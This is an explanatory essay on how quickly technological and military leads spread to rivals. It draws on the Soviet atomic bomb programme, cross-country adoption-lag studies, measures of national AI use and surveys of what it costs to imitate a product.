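# How quickly technological and military leads spread to rivals

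## What is a technological lead, and how is it measured?

A technological lead is the advantage that a country, company or laboratory has while its rivals cannot yet do what it can do. The one ahead is the leader, and those trying to match it are followers. Leads bring profits in trade and can decide wars. In artificial intelligence (AI), there is a further worry that one developer might get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else before they catch up. How seriously to take that worry depends partly on how quickly followers have caught up in the past, which takes some care to measure.

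A time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. The atomic bomb is a convenient example because the dates are exact. The United States exploded the first one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. The Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949 with a plutonium bomb that was nearly identical to the Nagasaki bomb, according to Bowdoin College's *The Birth of the Semipalatinsk Test Site* (2023). The American lead in the summer of 1945 was therefore four years and six weeks.

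The capability gap is how much better the leader's technology is at one moment, measured as a ratio or a difference in score. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States already had well over a hundred. The US Department of Energy counts 2 weapons in the American stockpile in 1945 and 170 in 1949 (Vaynman and Williams (2005) give a rounder 200).

The size of the gap depends on what one counts. The Energy Department also recorded the total explosive power of the American stockpile, which works out to an average of about 20 kilotons per weapon in 1945 and about 25 in 1949. The Soviet Union was nearly level in power per weapon but far behind in the number of weapons.

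A lead in years can be converted into a capability gap using the speed at which the technology improves. If it gets 3% better every year, a four-year lead is a capability gap of 13%, since 1.03⁴ is about 1.13. If it doubles every year, the same lead is a sixteenfold gap. The gap, expressed as a ratio, equals the yearly improvement factor raised to the power of the lead in years, so it grows when progress speeds up even if the lead in years stays constant. The same formula converts a capability gap into years. A follower whose product is half as good as the leader's is one year behind in a field that doubles yearly, and about 23 years behind in a field that improves by 3% a year.

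Nobody can observe a time lead until the follower reaches the leader's current level, so people usually report how long ago the leader was where the follower is today. The two figures agree only if both sides move at the same pace. Suppose the leader doubles its performance every year, the follower doubles its own every six months, and the follower is now where the leader was four years ago. The follower needs four doublings to reach the leader's current level, which will take two years. The leader will have advanced further by then, so the follower will not catch up until four years from now.

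### What spreads, and by which routes

A technology also spreads in parts, so a single date like 29 August 1949 gives an incomplete picture. At least four things have to spread, and their speeds can differ greatly: the knowledge that the technology is possible, its design, the ability to manufacture it, and the organisation to use it well.

Knowledge that something is possible spreads with almost no effort. Every later bomb-builder has known from the start that a fission weapon can work. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* recounts how hard it was for the Americans to get started without that knowledge. The armed services had little interest in a fission weapon. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, set up three successive committees of the National Academy of Sciences, and asked President Roosevelt for approval only after one of them had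 stated that a bomb was feasible within a reasonable time. Physicists did not achieve a chain reaction until December 1942. Even in 1945 nobody was certain that implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with shaped explosives, would work, which is one reason for the Trinity test.

A weapon's design can also spread quickly to a rival. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, note that the Soviet Union had a sketch and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested it. If designs were all that mattered, the Soviet lag would have been close to zero.

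The Soviet Union spent most of the four years on manufacture. It had to build an entire nuclear industry, which took slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, had needed.

Organisation is easy to overlook because it is often in plain view. A bomb is of little military use without aircraft, trained crews and a plan, and a new machine does little for a factory whose managers run it like the old one. *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) lists methods of industrial and commercial organisation, alongside methods of production, among the things Western Europe and Japan could still learn from the United States in 1945. American firms were already using all of these methods, and much of this was hardly secret. Abramovitz added that schools and companies well suited to one technology may be poorly suited to the next, so a leader's organisation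 can become a handicap.

The routes by which these things reach a follower are few:

- Trade and licensing: the follower buys the product, the machines that make it, or the right to copy it.
- Publication: the leader's scientists or officials describe the technology in print.
- Imitation: the follower copies what it can see, or takes a finished example apart to work out how to make it, which engineers call reverse engineering.
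- Espionage: the follower steals plans, samples or data.
- Migration: people who have the skill move, or the follower hires them.
- Independent invention: the follower works the thing out for itself, perhaps knowing only that somebody else has managed it.

No single way of acquiring a technology gives a rival everything it needs. The Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb, contained much about the uranium weapon and little about the plutonium one. Iraq bought nuclear equipment before the 1991 Gulf War but, as Mackenzie and Spinardi report, needed time to learn to run it.

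### Tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity

Iraq's trouble with its purchases is an example of a general problem. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so can store in a document and copy. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain from practice and that documents do not fully convey. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." The standard example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain.

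Dennis gives examples from laboratories. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, but other laboratories often could not get their cyclotrons to work without one of Lawrence's students. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the decade, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he decided to build his own. The American weapons laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good bomb designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 such designers.

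His most striking case is the Livermore laboratory in California, which the United States founded in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, where the first bombs came from. Livermore's designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests fizzled, and one failed to knock over the tower that held the device. The case is imperfect evidence that the designers failed for lack of experience, because they were also deliberately trying designs and materials unlike those of Los Alamos, which explains part of the failure.

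Tacit knowledge also does not stay tacit for ever. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, at first worked only for the one technician in each laboratory who had the skill. Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Once manufacturers build a skill into equipment, followers can buy the equipment instead of learning the skill, and the leader loses the advantage that the skill gave it. The protection a leader gets from tacit knowledge therefore depends on how old the technology is. Dennis estimates that lacking tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but that the programme will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. In the terms used above, tacit knowledge adds to the time lead.

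A recipient may still be unable to use the knowledge it obtains. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to see the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. For example, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal picked up a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who began with LISP. Similarly, firms that do their own research are better at using other people's, and firms that run their own factories are quicker to recognise a better way of running them.

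Research spending therefore produces both new results and the ability to copy those of others. A firm that stops investing in a field early may later be unable to judge or use what others have found. For countries, the capacity to absorb technology must also include the skills, suppliers and organisation that a follower needs before it can use outside knowledge. Abramovitz called something similar "social capability", but admitted that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it." If the only evidence that a country could absorb a technology is that it did, the concept explains nothing. It is useful only where one can identify the missing engineers or suppliers beforehand.

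### The advantage of backwardness

The best-known argument that followers have advantages as well as handicaps comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Marx had written that the advanced country shows the backward one its own future. Gerschenkron (1962) called this a half-truth in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, which opens with a conference paper he wrote in 1951. He argued that latecomers industrialise differently, and at a different speed, because they are late.

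The claim is mainly that a latecomer can adopt a backlog of inventions that others have paid for. Lin (2016), in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*, adds a point he also finds in Gerschenkron: the latecomer can go straight to the newest methods without resistance from people who make their living from the old ones. Where it lacks something the pioneer had, it finds a substitute. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, gives the main examples: large banks supplied the capital for German industry, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state played a more direct role. The further behind a country starts, the faster it should grow once industrialization begins. St John (2021), in *Gerschenkron's Model of Industrialization in the Context of Economic Backwardness*, puts industrial growth at 2 to 3% a year in Britain during its Industrial Revolution, around 6% in Germany and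 8% in Russia in the 1890s. These rates fit the predicted order, but they are weak evidence because a small industrial base grows quickly in percentage terms whatever the reason. St John himself thinks the model is too loosely specified to be convincing.

Abramovitz offered a clearer explanation of catching up. When a leader replaces a twenty-year-old machine that was the best available when installed with the best now available, it gains twenty years of progress. A follower may replace a machine of the same age that was already thirty years out of date when installed, and so gains fifty. As the follower modernises, these gains shrink and catching up slows. He checked this against productivity figures for 16 countries from 1870 to 1979 and found that those with the lowest starting productivity grew fastest, almost without exception. The rank correlation between starting level and later growth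 was −0.97, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order. The pattern was much less reliable over shorter periods. It vanished across the Second World War and was faint after 1973. The sample also included only countries that had industrialised by the time the figures were compiled, so it is bound to overstate the support for his theory.

Most of the convergence disappears when the rest of the world is included. South Korea rose from 9% of American income per head in 1950 to 63% in 2008, but Lin counts only a handful of such cases. Venezuela fell from 78% to 34% over the same years. Throughout the twentieth century, more than 80% of countries had at most half the American income per head.

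Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, show how both halves of this record can be true. In their model, a country that falls further behind has more technology to borrow, so its growth rises until it matches the leader's. A country that gets close has less left to borrow, so its growth slows. All countries end up growing at the same rate, each at a fixed distance from the frontier that depends on its absorptive capacity, along with its institutions and credit. Backwardness therefore stops a follower from falling ever further behind but does not let it catch up fully. Scholars of international relations have often applied Gerschenkron's phrase to weapons, assuming that rising powers can copy advanced arms quickly and cheaply. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) disputes this on the ground that modern weapons have become too complex to copy easily.

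### The average follower and the strongest rival

Figures like Lin's are averages over countries, most of which are not rivals of the United States, so they don't show that technological leads over rivals last for generations. They can give that impression because, if the leading economy grows by 2% a year, as the American one roughly did, a country at half its level is 35 years behind and a country at a tenth is more than a century behind.

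The atomic bomb shows how much a lead over the strongest rival can differ from a lead over the average country. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up with the United States. Fifty years after Hiroshima, Mackenzie and Spinardi could name only four other countries that had mastered the weapon (Britain, France, China and India), plus a few, such as Israel, that had held back from an open test. By that count, the typical country still had no bomb and was more than half a century behind. Many of those countries had never tried to build one. An average mixes states that cannot copy a technology with states that do not want to, while the strongest rival usually has both the means and a pressing reason to copy it.

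The average lag across countries is the right figure for estimating when a vaccine or a power loom will benefit most of humanity. A leader hoping to dominate has to worry about the shortest lag among its competitors, and the average is a poor guide to that. As the number of capable competitors grows, the shortest lag can fall even if the average stays the same, and it cannot rise.

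## How long have new technologies taken to reach other countries?

Economists have measured the average lag across countries far more thoroughly than the lag between rivals. The best-known estimate comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster, and differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

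The 45-year figure is an average adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first real use in a country. Hardly any countries recorded when real use of the telephone or the tractor began, so Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn inferred the dates from how use grew afterwards.

### How to date an arrival from a curve

The data come from the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset, which Comin and Hobijn assembled. It covers 104 technologies in about 160 countries over the last 200 years. It measures some technologies by the number of pieces of equipment, such as telephones, trucks or computers, and others by output, such as tons of steel from electric furnaces.

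On a graph over time, the logarithm of a country's telephones relative to the size of its economy rises steeply at first and then flattens. The curves for different countries have much the same shape, but a country's curve is further to the right if it got the telephone later, and lower if it has fewer telephones for the size of its economy even after many years. Comin and Hobijn used the sideways shift to estimate the adoption lag. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to the vertical shift, which gives the intensity of use, or how widely a country uses a technology once it has arrived.

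In simplified form, their equation is:

log(use) = a + log(income) − w + b·t + c·log(t − τ − D)

Here t is the current year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The term a mostly reflects how intensively the country uses the technology, and w adjusts for the country's wages, which affect what the technology costs to use. b and c describe the technology and are the same for every country. Comin and Mestieri estimated them using data from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records.

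The last term makes it possible to date the technology's arrival. It grows at a rate proportional to one divided by the number of years since arrival, so it grows four times as fast after five years as after twenty. A country whose growth in use is slowing sharply must therefore have started recently. The records need not go back to the first telephone, as long as they cover part of the slowdown.

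The equation has to include income because richer countries buy more of almost everything. Without it, a poor country's small number of telephones would look like a problem specific to telephones. Rising income would also change the shape of the curve, distorting the estimated date of arrival. The method assumes that demand for a technology grows in proportion to income. When Comin and Mestieri tested this by estimating the relationship instead, the new lags had a correlation of 0.95 with the old ones.

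The method fails when the records cover only the straight part of the curve, and it then sometimes dates a country's adoption to well before the technology was invented. Comin and Mestieri discarded such results, along with imprecise ones, and kept 65% of their country-technology pairs.

### From spindles to the internet

Comin and Mestieri applied the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and got an average lag of 42 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), added mobile networks, electric cars, and solar and wind power. It covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The three averages are close partly because the studies used much the same data and method, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

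An average of about 40 years conceals an enormous range. These are some of Comin and Mestieri's estimates, in years after invention:

| Technology | Invented | Average lag | Fastest tenth of countries | Median country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 | 58 or less | 167 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 21 or less | 107 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 4 or less | 52 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 16 or less | 49 |
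| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 6 or less | 33 |
| Oxygen steel furnace | 1950 | 13 | 5 or less | 13 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 or less | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3 or less | 7 |

Fink and colleagues estimate that spindles took an average of 117 years to reach other countries, while 4G mobile networks took 2. Skilled emigrants took spinning machinery to a few countries much sooner than that average. The study also found that differences between technologies alone account for 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone account for 28%.

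Some recent technologies have still spread slowly. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 56 years for solar power, counting from the first silicon cell in 1954, and 37 years for electric cars, counting from a General Motors prototype in 1973. Mobile phones and the internet could spread through equipment that people buy piece by piece or through existing networks. Electric cars needed charging stations, and for decades few governments gave buyers any incentive to choose them.

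### Earlier arrival, lighter use

Lags have shortened most in the countries that used to wait longest, but differences in how intensively countries use new technologies widened, at least until recently. In an earlier draft under the same title, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) illustrate both trends with two pairs of countries. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships trails Britain's by 131 years, while Vietnam's curve for computers trails the American one by only 11 years.

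Vietnam waited a twelfth as long for computers as Indonesia did for ships, but its shortfall in use was twice as large. Relative to the size of their economies, Britain had about two and a half times as much shipping as Indonesia, while the United States had about five times as many computers as Vietnam. These ratios come from the vertical gaps, which are 0.9 for ships and 1.6 for computers in logarithms (e^0.9 is about 2.5 and e^1.6 is about 5).

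The same pattern holds across the full set of technologies. Comin and Mestieri compared 17 countries that the economic historian Angus Maddison classed as Western, including Japan, with the rest of the world. For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was 0.8% shorter in the Western countries and 1.1% shorter elsewhere, but intensity of use in the other countries fell by 0.5% relative to the West. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the two trends together produce three quarters of that increase, with late arrival contributing most in the nineteenth century and less intensive use contributing most in the twentieth.

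Comin and Mestieri estimate that countries outside the West use technologies, on average, 47% as intensively as Western countries. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use them 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the averages behind them seem to include the rich countries. A separate calculation by Fink and colleagues gives 44%.

Latecomers can catch up in each technology even as newer ones open larger gaps, so the gap in telephones can be closing while a larger one opens in computers. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4% a year, enough to halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

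Some evidence suggests that the intensity gap has also begun to narrow for the newest technologies. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), which builds on the work of Fink and colleagues, describes a gap that widened through most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and is now closing. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use 3G networks at 98% of the intensity of advanced ones and 4G at 135%. The two groups are level on wind power.

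This is weak evidence for a general reversal. The study's only technologies from after 1990 are 2G, 3G and 4G, and the method gave usable results for just 23 of the 110 countries with 2G data. The mobile figures also include everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it. Coverage cannot exceed 100% of the population, so the gap had to shrink as the slower countries finished building their networks. The internet estimate, which is based on users, is still only 44%. WIPO's own chapter, *How do new technologies diffuse?*, warns that the narrowing may partly reflect the low cost of these technologies.

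How quickly a technology spreads also depends on what people use it for. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, extended the CHAT data and separated technologies that people consume, such as vaccines, from those that firms use to produce things. Use per person converged strongly across countries for consumer technologies, but more slowly and only partly for production technologies. A country's ability to compete or arm itself depends more on production technologies.

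### What the averages leave out

All of these technologies eventually spread. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 of the 104 technologies in CHAT because the records covered many rich and poor countries and went back to the early years of use. This excluded any technology that never got beyond three or four countries, so the averages understate how long technologies in general take to spread.

These averages also include no weapons. Companies that made tractors and telephones wanted foreign customers, but a government with a new weapon usually wants to keep it from its rivals. Secrecy should lengthen the lag for weapons, and rivals' urgency to catch up should shorten it. Civilian averages cannot show which effect is larger.

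Using a technology for the first time is also much easier than mastering it. A country counts as having adopted air travel once its airlines carry passengers, even if they buy every aircraft abroad. An adoption lag for aircraft is therefore a poor guide to how long a country would need to build a jet engine.

WIPO has used patents to try to measure something closer to mastery. It looked for inventions that combined existing technical knowledge in a new way and timed how long inventors in each country took to build on them. On average, inventors in India took 11 years to build on a breakthrough from India, while inventors in the United States took three. Americans reused 70% of the new combinations from China within five years, while the Chinese reused less than 5% of those from the United States.

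These figures fit Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity, but they are of little use for judging China today, because the analysis spans five decades and for much of that time China had few inventors who filed patents. China's use of foreign science has since grown quickly. Chinese patents cited 2.5% of American scientific papers from 1985–1995 and 8.8% of those from 2016–2022.

The averages also draw mostly on data from poor countries. In Comin and Mestieri's data, 66% of the country-technology pairs come from countries that were in the poorest third of the world in 2000, and only 22% come from the West.

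### Lags among rich countries

Comin and Mestieri's trend lines give a typical lag of 37 years in the West and 79 years elsewhere for a technology invented in 1820. The lags fall to 20 and 34 years for one invented in 1900, and to 11 and 16 years for one invented in 1973. The same calculation with Fink and colleagues' figures gives about 14 years for both groups by 1973.

Even an 11-year adoption lag overstates how far one rich country trails another, because the lag is counted from invention and includes the time the leading country took to adopt the technology. Electric cars are the clearest case. Their average lag was 37 years, but four fifths of the countries fell between 36 and 38. Hardly any country was far behind any other, because they had all waited for the technology to become practical.

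For personal computers, the fastest tenth of countries had a lag of 11 years or less and the median country had a lag of 14, so a typical country was about three years behind the early ones. The gap was about four years for the internet. It was much wider for older technologies, at 27 years for cars and 48 for the telephone. These figures compare the early countries with the median of a mostly poor group, so the gap between two rich countries was probably smaller.

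Differences in how much countries use a technology last longer than differences in when they start using it. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures how many years earlier the United States had reached another country's current level of use per person. In 2002 Spain had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. The average lag for 127 countries was 18 years. Spain was far richer than most of these countries, but its lag was only five years shorter than the average.

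The country where a technology is invented can fall behind others in using it. Motorola made the first public call on a portable cell phone in 1973, in the United States. By 2002, 32 of 145 countries had more cell phones per person than the United States, including Japan, South Korea and almost all of Western Europe.

Sometimes the leader deliberately helps its followers. After the Second World War, the United States sent specialists to Western Europe, and later to Japan, and invited Europeans to study American factories. *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) compared how ten technologies spread in 39 countries before and after the war. Countries that received substantial American aid shortened their delays in adopting technologies invented after 1850 by about four years more than other countries did, but their delays for older technologies grew.

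The United States did not choose these countries at random, so the aid may not fully explain their faster adoption. Comin and Hobijn argue that a general recovery would have sped up the adoption of old and new technologies alike, so a transfer of know-how is a more likely explanation. The four-year gain is modest given that the leader was trying to help and that the typical Western lag for an invention of 1900 was 20 years.

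These figures are also limited for military purposes because Maddison's Western group consists of the United States and countries that have mostly been its allies or friendly neutrals since 1945. The Soviet Union and China both fall into "the rest", alongside countries that lacked their scientists and their reasons to hurry. The lag among rich countries is closer to the lag between rivals than the world average is, but it leaves out the United States' two most important rivals after 1945.

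### How quickly countries have taken up AI

Measured by first use, generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) has had almost no adoption lag. WIPO reports that people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. The US share of traffic to generative AI services fell from more than 70% at first to about 25% a month later, and then to close to 20%. Users could reach these services over the existing internet, and many of the tools cost them little or nothing.

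Intensity of use varies much more. The most regular figures come from Microsoft. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for estimating the share of working-age people in 147 economies who use AI tools. The method takes anonymised records of activity on Microsoft's products and adjusts them for access to devices and for use on mobile phones. The estimates for 2025 come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and those for early 2026 from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The latest world figure is as reported by IT-Online, a South African technology news site. The "Global North" is roughly the richer countries and the "Global South" the poorer ones.

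| Share of working-age people using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |

The gap between the North's and the South's shares grew from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points in about a year, and Microsoft describes the divide as widening. In relative terms the gap barely changed, because both shares grew at nearly the same percentage rate. The North's share was 1.75 times the South's at the start and 1.79 times at the end.

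Misra and colleagues found that AI use rises with national income, but there are large exceptions. WIPO lists India, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and Mexico among the countries that use generative AI far more than expected for their income. Differences among rich countries are as large as those between the Global North and South. In early 2026, the share of people using AI was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st.

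These figures are a poor measure of who leads in the technology itself, as the American ranking shows, because American companies build most of the strongest models. Someone in Abu Dhabi or Manila can use a model that runs in an American data centre, which raises the local adoption figure even if no one there can train such a model. Researchers measure the lag between AI developers separately, by comparing their models.

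Microsoft's figures are also least reliable for some of the United States' main rivals. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) says that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

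## How much cheaper and faster is imitation than invention?

Using someone else's technology, as people in Abu Dhabi can do with American AI models, is much cheaper than making a rival version. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner were the first to measure the cost of making a rival version, in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981). On average, a firm that copied a new product spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long.

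"Imitation Costs and Patents," a 1981 paper by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, examined 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Mansfield and his coauthors chose firms more or less at random from the major ones in the northeastern United States, then chose products the same way from those the firms had recently introduced. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products, so the cost and time figures for those come from experience. For the 14 that nobody had yet copied, the innovating firm estimated what a rival would need.

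Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* defines imitation cost as everything the copier spends up to launch, including applied research, specifications, a prototype or pilot plant, factory and equipment, manufacturing and marketing start-up, and inventing around the original's patent if it has one. Imitation time runs from the start of the copier's applied research, if any, to the day its product goes on sale. The imitation cost and time ratios are these figures divided by the innovator's own cost and time.

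Suppose an innovator spends $10 million and five years on a product. At the average ratios, a copier spends $6.5 million and three and a half years. If the copier starts the day the original goes on sale, the innovator has a lead of three and a half years.

Few products were close to the average. Only about half had a cost ratio between 0.40 and 0.90, and about half had a time ratio between 0.40 and 1.00. In the example, a copier might spend $4 million to $9 million and take two to five years, though a result outside those ranges would not be surprising. Products that were expensive to copy also tended to take a long time to copy.

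For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copies were no better than the originals. In many of these cases, long experience with related products had given the innovator tacit knowledge that its patents did not disclose and its rivals could not easily get. The Soviet Union likewise took slightly longer to copy the atomic bomb than the United States took to invent it.

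The sample is small and biased in both directions. All 48 products reached the market, but an innovator also pays for projects that never do. A copier can wait and choose only the successes, so the true saving is probably larger than a third. On the other hand, most of the copiers were established competitors that already had laboratories, factories and customers. A firm or country without these would save less. The figures also cover only legal copying, so they don't show how much a stolen blueprint would save.

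### What managers estimated

Two larger surveys asked managers what copying usually costs in their industry. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues received answers from 650 American research managers in 130 lines of business, and published the results in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987). Harabi surveyed 358 Swiss firms in 1988 and reported the results in *Innovation versus Imitation* (1991). The American figures below are for products and show the range that contains the median industry. The Swiss figures are medians for products and manufacturing processes together.

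| Type of innovation | Cost of copying, US | Cost of copying, Switzerland | Time to copy, US | Time to copy, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 80% | 1–3 years | 2 years |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 50% | 1–3 years | 16 months |
| Typical, patented | 51–75% | 70% | 1–3 years | 18 months |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50% | 40% | 6–12 months | 10 months |

The two surveys agree closely, and Mansfield's average of 65% is in the middle of their range. The survey answers are opinions about typical cases, however, and American managers in the same industry often disagreed. They disagreed so much about cost that Levin and colleagues could not establish clear differences between industries, although they could for time. Levin and colleagues also asked for the cost of copying as a share of the innovator's research and development (R&D) cost, whereas Mansfield's figures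 included factories and marketing.

Major innovations are harder to copy than typical ones. In 42 of 127 American industries, the median respondent said copying a major patented product would cost more than the original R&D or could not be done in time to affect the market.

Patents usually explain only a small part of this. The firms Mansfield studied estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 30% for drugs, 10% for chemicals and 7% for electronics and machinery. The effect was largest for drugs because, without patents, a rival could often find out a drug's composition quickly and cheaply. Managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues put the effect higher, at 40 percentage points of the innovator's cost for drugs, 25 to 30 for chemicals and 7 to 15 for electronics.

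A few patents made copying much more expensive or much slower. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, lists estimates for 33 products. A patent added less than 20% to the cost of copying 23 of them, but at least doubled it for six. Firms believed that patents had delayed the first copier by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years of their launch. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the innovator would have had to publish what it was keeping secret.

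A government copying a rival's weapon need not respect patents, so the unpatented rows of the table seem the better guide to competition between states. Those rows suggest that copying is cheap, but Levin and colleagues found that it was still very expensive in several industries where patents gave little protection, including guided missiles. They thought this was probably because such complex products are costly to reverse engineer.

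### What a copier saves and what it still has to pay for

A copier mainly saves on the search for a workable design. An innovator tries designs that fail, without knowing whether any will work, while a copier knows that at least one does and can use a finished example to rule out many alternatives. Distillation, which trains one AI model on another's outputs, can save some of the same search.

Research and design are often less than half the cost of a new product, which limits the saving. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, breaks down what American firms spent on products they introduced in 1985:

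| Stage | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Applied research | 18% |
| Specifications | 8% |
| Prototype or pilot plant | 17% |
| Tooling, equipment and factories | 23% |
| Manufacturing start-up | 17% |
| Marketing start-up | 17% |

A copier that skipped the first three stages and saved nothing on the others would still pay 57% of the innovator's cost. The average copier in the 1981 study paid 65%. This roughly fits the idea that copiers avoid most of the research and design but little else, though the comparison is rough because the two studies cover different products.

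The copier still has to build or adapt a factory, find suppliers and train staff, and a state that organises the copying faces the same costs. The copier also has to repeat some of the innovator's failed trials, because a finished product reveals more about its design than about how to make it. Managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues rated how well reverse engineering works as a way of learning about a rival's technology, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). They gave it 4.8 for products but only 4.1 for manufacturing processes.

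In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) observed that engineers usually cannot find the know-how they lack in publications, because much of it is highly specialised and unpublished. They have to work it out themselves or ask other specialists, who are often engineers at competing firms. The managers rated a firm's own R&D as the best way to learn about a rival's technology, at 5.0 for products and 4.8 for processes, ahead of both licensing and reverse engineering. This supports Cohen and Levinthal's argument that firms need their own research to make use of other people's.

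A firm also has less to gain from copying as it improves. Liao's *Laggards imitate, leaders innovate* found that imitation raises productivity more in lagging firms than in leading ones, while innovation raises it more in leading firms. The evidence suggested that this is because a highly productive firm has fewer better firms to copy and must search harder for something worth copying. The result agrees with the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which a country's growth slows as it nears the frontier.

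### How soon rivals find out

Rivals can't start copying an innovation until they learn of it. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) surveyed 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information on how it worked within about a year.

These delays can matter as much as the speed of copying. Take the five-year, $10 million product again, and suppose a rival hears of the project 18 months after it begins. If the rival starts its own project at once, it has no finished product to examine and may need the full five years and $10 million, so it would launch 18 months after the innovator. If it waits until a year after the innovator's launch, when it knows how the product works, it can copy the product for $6.5 million in three and a half years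 and launch four and a half years after the innovator. In this example, waiting saves $3.5 million but delays the rival's launch by three years.

A company may copy a product more slowly to save money, but a government that fears a rival's weapon will usually spend more to match it sooner. Average imitation times for commercial products could therefore overstate the lag between military rivals, at least where the follower learns of the project early and can afford to develop its own version.

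Hearing about a technology is also quicker than building on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long ideas take to spread through the American economy. The most common lag between firms averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's because they end when another firm cites the work, which may be well after that firm learns of it.

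### Why being first pays even when copying is easy

If a rival can copy a product for two thirds of the cost, it may seem odd that firms bother to invent anything. Managers in both countries explained that they mostly rely on advantages other than patents. Harabi (1994), in *Appropriability of Technical Innovations*, used much the same questions as Levin and colleagues, with the same scale from 1 to 7:

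| What protects an innovation | Products, US | Products, Switzerland | Processes, US | Processes, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.1 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

A firm's costs fall as it gains experience making a product, an effect called the learning curve. An imitator that reaches the market two years late has a working product, but the innovator has had two years to cut its costs and win customers. Secrecy protects processes better than products, because a firm has to show its products to customers but can keep visitors out of its factory.

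Levin and colleagues found almost no relationship across industries between how well a head start protected innovators and how much time or money copying took. Firms could profit from a head start even when rivals copied them quickly.

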